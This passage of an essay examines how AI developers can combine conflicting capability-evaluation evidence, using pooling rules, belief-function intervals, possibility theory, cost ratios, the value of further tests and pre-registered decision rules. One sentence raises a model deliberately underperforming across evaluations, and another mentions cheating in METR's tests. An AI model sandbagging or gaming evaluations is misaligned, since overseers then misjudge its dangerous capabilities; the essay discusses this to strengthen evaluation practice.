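Worst-case reasoning has to exclude some outcomes, or every decision would depend on the worst outcome anyone can imagine. Critics can object that possibility theory gives no way to choose which ones. If an assessor gives a possibility of 1 to anything that nobody has ruled out, an alien invasion would be as possible as a pandemic started with the help of an AI model, and a developer who acted on possibility alone would never release anything.

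One reply is that possibility has degrees, so general knowledge can lower an outcome's possibility even when nobody has tested for it. The known difficulty of interstellar travel is evidence against an alien invasion, while recent benchmark results are evidence that AI models could help with biology. This answers the objection for aliens, but not for outcomes people know almost nothing about.

A developer can also look for evidence in favour of an outcome, which the theory measures separately as necessity. If a developer takes costly action only when an outcome's necessity or belief is above zero, merely imagining the outcome will never trigger that action. But a dangerous capability that nobody has tested for also has a necessity of zero, so developers could avoid costly action by not testing. The policy works only if developers must also test for the outcomes that remain highly possible.

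Defenders can add that probability theory has the same problem, because analysts using either theory must justify their numbers from outside it. Eisenberg and Alderson argue that analysts can assign a possibility to an event without any data, whereas a probability for the same event would be spurious. The essay on existential risk starts from a similar point, that two people who announced an 80% chance of an alien landing would still have to show their evidence.

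In practice, analysts limit which events count. Eisenberg and Alderson describe two kinds of limit. A plausibility filter removes every event whose possibility is below a chosen value, and an attack budget limits the number of parts an attacker can disable at once. Changing the value of either limit can change the result. In the power-grid example, the rare blackout has a possibility of 0.0012, which is its probability divided by that of normal operation. It remains the worst case with a filter of 0.001, but a filter of 0.002 removes it, and the planner would prevent the large blackout instead. Eisenberg and Alderson also report that after a slight change in the attack budget, an analysis can identify completely different parts of a system as critical.

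For capability evaluations, an attack budget is easier to justify than a filter on possibility. A developer can specify the attacker's skills, money, time and access to the model, and outsiders can dispute each of these. Nobody can give comparable reasons for counting outcomes with a possibility of 0.002 but excluding those with 0.001. The budget also shows what evaluators need to test. If it includes a team with a trained biologist and six months to work, a short trial with novices cannot rule out extreme help for that team, so the trial's assessor should not assign that outcome a zero.

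## Deciding what to do with the combined result

A combined probability of 35% doesn't tell a developer whether to restrict a model. The developer also has to weigh two possible mistakes, which are restricting a model that has not crossed the threshold and releasing one that has without stronger safeguards. Let the needless restriction cost 1 and the missed crossing cost k. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected costs are

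Release: p × k

Restrict: 1 − p

Restricting is cheaper when pk is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the developer should restrict the model when the probability that it has crossed the capability threshold is above 50%. If missing a crossing is three times as bad as restricting the model unnecessarily, the cut-off falls to 25%.

### When the choice of pooling rule matters

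In the invented example, the linear pool gives 35%, the logarithmic pool 25% and the Bayesian product 11%. Restriction is therefore justified when k is above about 1.9 under the linear pool, 3.05 under the logarithmic pool and 8 under the product, so the choice of rule affects the decision only if k is between 1.9 and 8. The choice between single sources matters over a much wider range, since the benchmark (A) alone would justify restriction when k is above 0.67 and the novice trial (B) alone only when k is above 19.

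A ratio of 8 is low for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Kaur considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The cut-off is then about 1%, and all three rules favour restriction by a wide margin. For the gravest harms, a developer could often skip the argument about pooling rules, provided that no source puts the probability of serious help at zero. If B's assessor had moved the 5% for serious help to modest help, the logarithmic pool and the product would both give zero and never favour restriction, however large k was, while the linear pool would still give 33%.

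k also depends on the restriction. Suppose k is 2 for withholding a model and 20 for closer monitoring, which is much less burdensome. The cut-offs are then 33% and 4.8%, so the linear pool supports both measures, while the other two rules support only monitoring. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers use thresholds to decide when to stop a release, while others use them to add safeguards in steps. Adding safeguards in steps suits uncertain evidence better because each step can have its own cut-off. Similarly, for Hill, the confidence a decision maker needs depends on the importance of the decision.

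Nobody can measure k precisely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes deriving common thresholds for misuse from expected harm, but says that expert estimates of uplift at each stage of an attack, a key input for biological risks, are still missing. But the developer in the example needs only a rough figure, because any k above 8 leads to the same decision.

Deciding whose losses should count is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), discussing when an AI system should face an audit, notes that stakeholders may differ in how far they tolerate needless burdens and missed dangers. Suppose a missed crossing harms society 20 times as much as a needless restriction, but the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm and all the harm from the restriction. The developer's k is then 2, and its cut-off is 33% instead of 4.8%. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer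 to set k. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### Deciding from an interval

Belief functions give an interval instead of a single probability. For A and B, Dempster's rule gives 0.29 to 0.51 and Yager's rule gives 0.20 to 0.66. With k = 3, the cut-off is 0.25. Dempster's interval lies entirely above the cut-off, so restriction is the better choice throughout it. Yager's interval includes the cut-off, so release would be the better choice if the probability were below 0.25.

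Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews several ways to resolve such cases. Each option now has a range of expected costs, from the most favourable treatment of the uncommitted support to the least favourable:

Release: from k × Bel to k × Pl

Restrict: from 1 − Pl to 1 − Bel

Here Bel and Pl are the belief and plausibility that the model has crossed the threshold. Under Yager's rule with k = 3, the expected loss is 0.60 to 1.98 for release and 0.34 to 0.80 for restriction.

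The cautious criterion compares the worst figures, 1.98 and 0.80, and so favours restriction. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best figures:

α × worst + (1 − α) × best

The weight α, called the pessimism index, ranges from 0 to 1. One interpretation is that α is the decision maker's own probability that the unknown part will turn out badly. In this example, restriction leads to a smaller loss at both α = 0 and α = 1, so the developer chooses restriction whatever the value of α.

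A third method, which Philippe Smets advocated, splits uncommitted support equally among the outcomes it covers and then uses the ordinary cut-off. Yager's result leaves 0.46 of the support uncommitted. Half of this goes to the two levels above the threshold, so the probability of a crossing becomes 0.20 + 0.23 = 0.43. The table shows how large k must be before each criterion favours restriction.

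| Criterion | Dempster, A and B | Yager, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict if any part of the interval is above the cut-off | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Compare worst cases (cautious) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Split ignorance equally | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Compare best cases | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Restrict only if the whole interval is above the cut-off | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The three middle criteria differ little here. It makes a larger difference whether a developer restricts or releases the model when the evidence doesn't show which is better. Despite its name, the "cautious" criterion guards against needless restriction as well as missed danger. A developer whose only aim is to avoid missing a danger would use the first row.

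Splitting ignorance equally still requires a choice, because the result depends on how the developer divides the outcomes. If serious and extreme help were one level, the probability would fall to 0.35, and k would have to exceed 1.8 instead of 1.3. Denœux illustrates the problem with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. Splitting one scenario into two, with and without life on Mars, changes which stock looks best under an equal split. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) adds that people adopt belief functions mainly to avoid such ad hoc splitting. Smets defends the equal split by arguing that a person who acts on anything other than probabilities could accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. That explains why a decision maker might want some probability, but it doesn't justify getting it from an equal split.

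All these calculations treat the intervals as limits on a probability, but Lohn warned that this interpretation may no longer hold once sources conflict. The calculations are also sensitive to small changes. For example, adding the red team (C) lowers Dempster's interval to 0.24–0.44, so with k = 3 it is no longer entirely above the cut-off.

### What possibility and necessity can support

Under the rescaled minimum, crossing the threshold has a possibility of 0.43 and a necessity of 0. If these are the upper and lower limits on a probability, they support release when k is below 1.3, because even the upper limit is then under the cut-off. They can never prove that restriction is better, because the lower limit is zero, so a developer who waited for such proof would never restrict the model.

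Possibility theory also has decision criteria that don't treat its numbers as probabilities. Dubois, Guillaume and Rico (2023), in *Eliciting Hybrid Probability-Possibility Functions and Their Decision Evaluation Models*, give an optimistic and a pessimistic criterion. The pessimistic one scores each option by

the smallest value, over all levels x, of max( 1 − π(x), u(x) )

where u(x) is how satisfactory the option would be if x were the true level, from 0 to 1. An unsatisfactory outcome therefore lowers the score only to the extent that it is possible.

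Suppose releasing the model is fully satisfactory if it is below the threshold and completely unsatisfactory if it is above. The score for release is then the necessity that the model has not crossed it, 0.57. If a needless restriction has satisfaction r and a justified one is at least as satisfactory, restriction scores r. The developer should release the model if r is below 0.57 and restrict it if r is higher. If only two of the three sources are reliable, the necessity falls to 0 and restriction scores higher for any r above 0.

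Comparing 0.57 with r makes sense only if certainty and satisfaction share a scale, and it is hard to say what it means for a restriction to be as satisfactory as a claim is certain. The criterion also can't use k, because once a missed crossing has a satisfaction of 0, making it ten times as harmful doesn't change the decision. Possibility and necessity are therefore better for showing which outcomes the evidence leaves open than for weighing those outcomes against the drawbacks of safeguards.

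Dubois and colleagues propose a hybrid that assigns probabilities to the fully possible outcomes and possibilities to the rest. They describe a coin with an even chance of landing on heads or tails and a slight possibility of landing on its edge. In the evaluation example, the hybrid would be useful only if more than one level of help remained fully possible, as when two of three sources are reliable and both modest and serious help have a possibility of 1. The developer would still need probabilities for those two levels.

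### Whether intervals only postpone the choice

Critics complain that interval methods often fail to rank the options, but Denœux shows that this depends heavily on the criterion used. In his example with four stocks, one criterion rules out none of them, another leaves two, and a third leaves one. The choice of criterion also matters for Yager's result for k = 3. The strictest criterion doesn't rank the two options because their cost ranges overlap, while another favours restriction because both ends of its cost range are lower. A third requires restriction to cost less at every probability in the interval, and this fails at 0.20, where release costs 0.60 and restriction 0.80.

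The complaint is partly right. While the verdict is open, the model is still either available or restricted, so the effect is the same as if the developer had decided to release or restrict it. A policy that uses intervals therefore has to state a default. OpenAI had one in August 2026, when it restricted Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical. But an open verdict also shows that the decision depends on something the evaluators have not found out, which a single probability would not show. This is useful if they can still run another test.

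### When another test is worth its cost

The value of a test is how much it would reduce expected loss if the developer made the best use of the result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this value is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore the result. It is zero if no result would change the decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company where evaluation findings arrived every two weeks but the production system changed only three times. This suggests that the company had enough information but too little capacity to make repairs, although a policy of bundling changes would produce the same pattern.

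Suppose, with invented rates, that a new test raises an alarm for 80% of models that have crossed the threshold and 10% of those that have not. With k = 3 and the linear pool's 35%, the developer would restrict the model without the test, at an expected cost of 0.65. With the test, it would restrict after an alarm and release otherwise. The expected cost is then

0.35 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.275

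The test is worth 0.65 − 0.275 = 0.375 of the loss from a needless restriction. If the test's expense and delay together exceed that, the developer should decide without it. The table gives the same calculation for the other rules.

| Rule | Probability before | After an alarm | After no alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
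| Bayesian product | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The linear pool favours restriction before the test and the other two rules favour release, but all three lead to the same decision once the result is known, whatever it is. A moderately good test can therefore do more to settle the decision than arguing about which rule to use. The test is worth most under the logarithmic pool, where the probability is closest to the cut-off. These figures assume that the test's errors are independent of those in the earlier evaluations. If the model deliberately underperformed in all the evaluations, including this test, the absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

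If k is 100, the same test is useless because the developer would restrict the model whatever the result. Even without an alarm, the linear pool's probability would be 11%, far above the 1% cut-off. A clean result would change the decision only if it were at least 54 times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it. Benchmarks can rarely provide such evidence for rare harms. Kaur considers a case where dangerous models answer harmfully once in 100 prompts and acceptable models half as often, and calculates that moving from even odds to the 1% cut-off takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are 100 times lower, it takes about 92,000.

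A test that sharply separates dangerous models from safe ones is much more efficient. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the harm rate is one in 1,000. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failures provide less evidence than that one. Evaluators can measure the success rate against dangerous models by trying the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

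### Choosing the test

In the invented example, the best test is one whose result would depend on which explanation is correct. The table compares three explanations for the conflict between A and B.

| Explanation | New, unpublished questions | Larger trial with novices | Trial with trained users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's questions leaked into the training data | score falls | little uplift | little uplift |
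| The model has the knowledge but novices can't use it | score holds | little uplift | uplift |
| B was too small to detect a real effect | score holds | uplift | uplift |

New questions are the cheapest option and could settle the matter. If the score fell sharply on the new questions, the developer could drop A. Pooling only B and C gives 22.5% under the linear pool and less under the other two rules, so with k = 3 release would be the better choice under all three. If the score held, the developer would need a trial, and the threshold would determine which one. If the threshold covers attackers with some training, both remaining explanations suggest that the model is dangerous, and a trial with trained users would measure the effect directly. The developer would need the larger novice trial only if the threshold were limited to novices.

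Starting with less demanding tests also has legal support in the European Union, where regulators may not impose burdens disproportionate to their purpose. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should move to more demanding tests when the early ones are inconclusive, the model scores near the maximum, or the results suggest a higher risk. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

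Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the vulnerable code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and use the other two only if it found signs of risk. However, any low score may mean that the evaluators failed to draw out the model's abilities. Mougan and colleagues concede that there is no established method for weighing a test's information against its burden. The calculation above is one possible method, but it needs error rates that evaluators seldom have.

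### Who chooses the rule

A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the results can often choose the verdict. In the example with k = 3, a developer who wants to release the model can use the median grade or the logarithmic pool, whose 24.7% is just below the cut-off. A developer who wants to restrict it can use the highest grade or the linear pool, or merge the four levels before using the logarithmic pool, which raises the result to 27%. Either developer can also change the weights or k. Abuse is hard to spot because each of these choices is defensible.

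Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI developers have no such standard and must decide for themselves how much is enough. Barrett and colleagues also know of no standard guidelines on how these developers should assess confidence in a safety case.

The most direct remedy is to fix the decision rule in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, because disputes at that stage do much less damage than disputes over the final assessment. Kaur wants developers to register their decision criteria publicly before they decide whether to deploy a model. Kaur compares this with medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After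 failures such as thalidomide, medicine came to require pre-registered trials large enough to support their claims.

For a combined verdict, the registered plan should specify the levels of help, the combination rule, the weights, the reliability of each source, k, and what happens if a test breaks down. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests the useful standard that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. A developer could test its plan by giving two teams the same invented results and checking whether they reach the same verdict.

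A developer needs some freedom to depart from the registered rule because tests can produce surprises, such as the cheating in METR's tests. It can still be accountable if it publishes both the verdict under that rule and the one it adopted, and explains why they differ. Readers can then see how often the departures favour release.

Reporting the results under several rules is a weaker safeguard, but it takes little extra work. In the example, the developer could state that all three probabilistic rules lead to restriction if k is above 8 and to release if k is below 1.9. Discussion can then focus on the costs, which regulators and the public can debate without knowing how logarithmic pooling works. The developer should still choose the list of rules beforehand, since it could otherwise leave out rules whose results it dislikes. It also has to name one rule as the basis for the decision,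 or it will be free to pick whichever result it prefers.

The developer should publish dissent too, because pooling hides it. Three assessors who each say 35% produce the same linear pool as three who say 60%, 5% and 40%, but only the second group has a disagreement that another test might resolve. A useful record would give each assessor's original statement, the evidence behind it and the result that would change the assessor's mind. Assessors who expect public criticism may, however, move closer to the majority. Collecting their statements before they see one another's would reduce this pressure, and the developer could publish the statements without names.

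Outside reviewers can check both the plan and its use. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in external challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in a safety case. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove a developer's conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should also judge whether a test's design can support the claim the developer wants to make. To do this for a combined result, reviewers need the separate statements and the registered rule as well as the final figure. They would also need to see the plan before the tests begin, when they can object to a rule without knowing which verdict it will produce.

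The work could be divided further, as in Hill's account of policy advice. In his examples, officials such as the UK's chief scientific adviser summarise what experts believe, and someone else makes the decision. An AI developer could similarly have its evaluators combine the evidence, and have its board or a regulator set k without seeing the results. The evaluators would then have to break the registered rule to lower the probability and justify a release. The board or regulator could not adjust the costs to fit the probability, because it would not know the probability when it set k.
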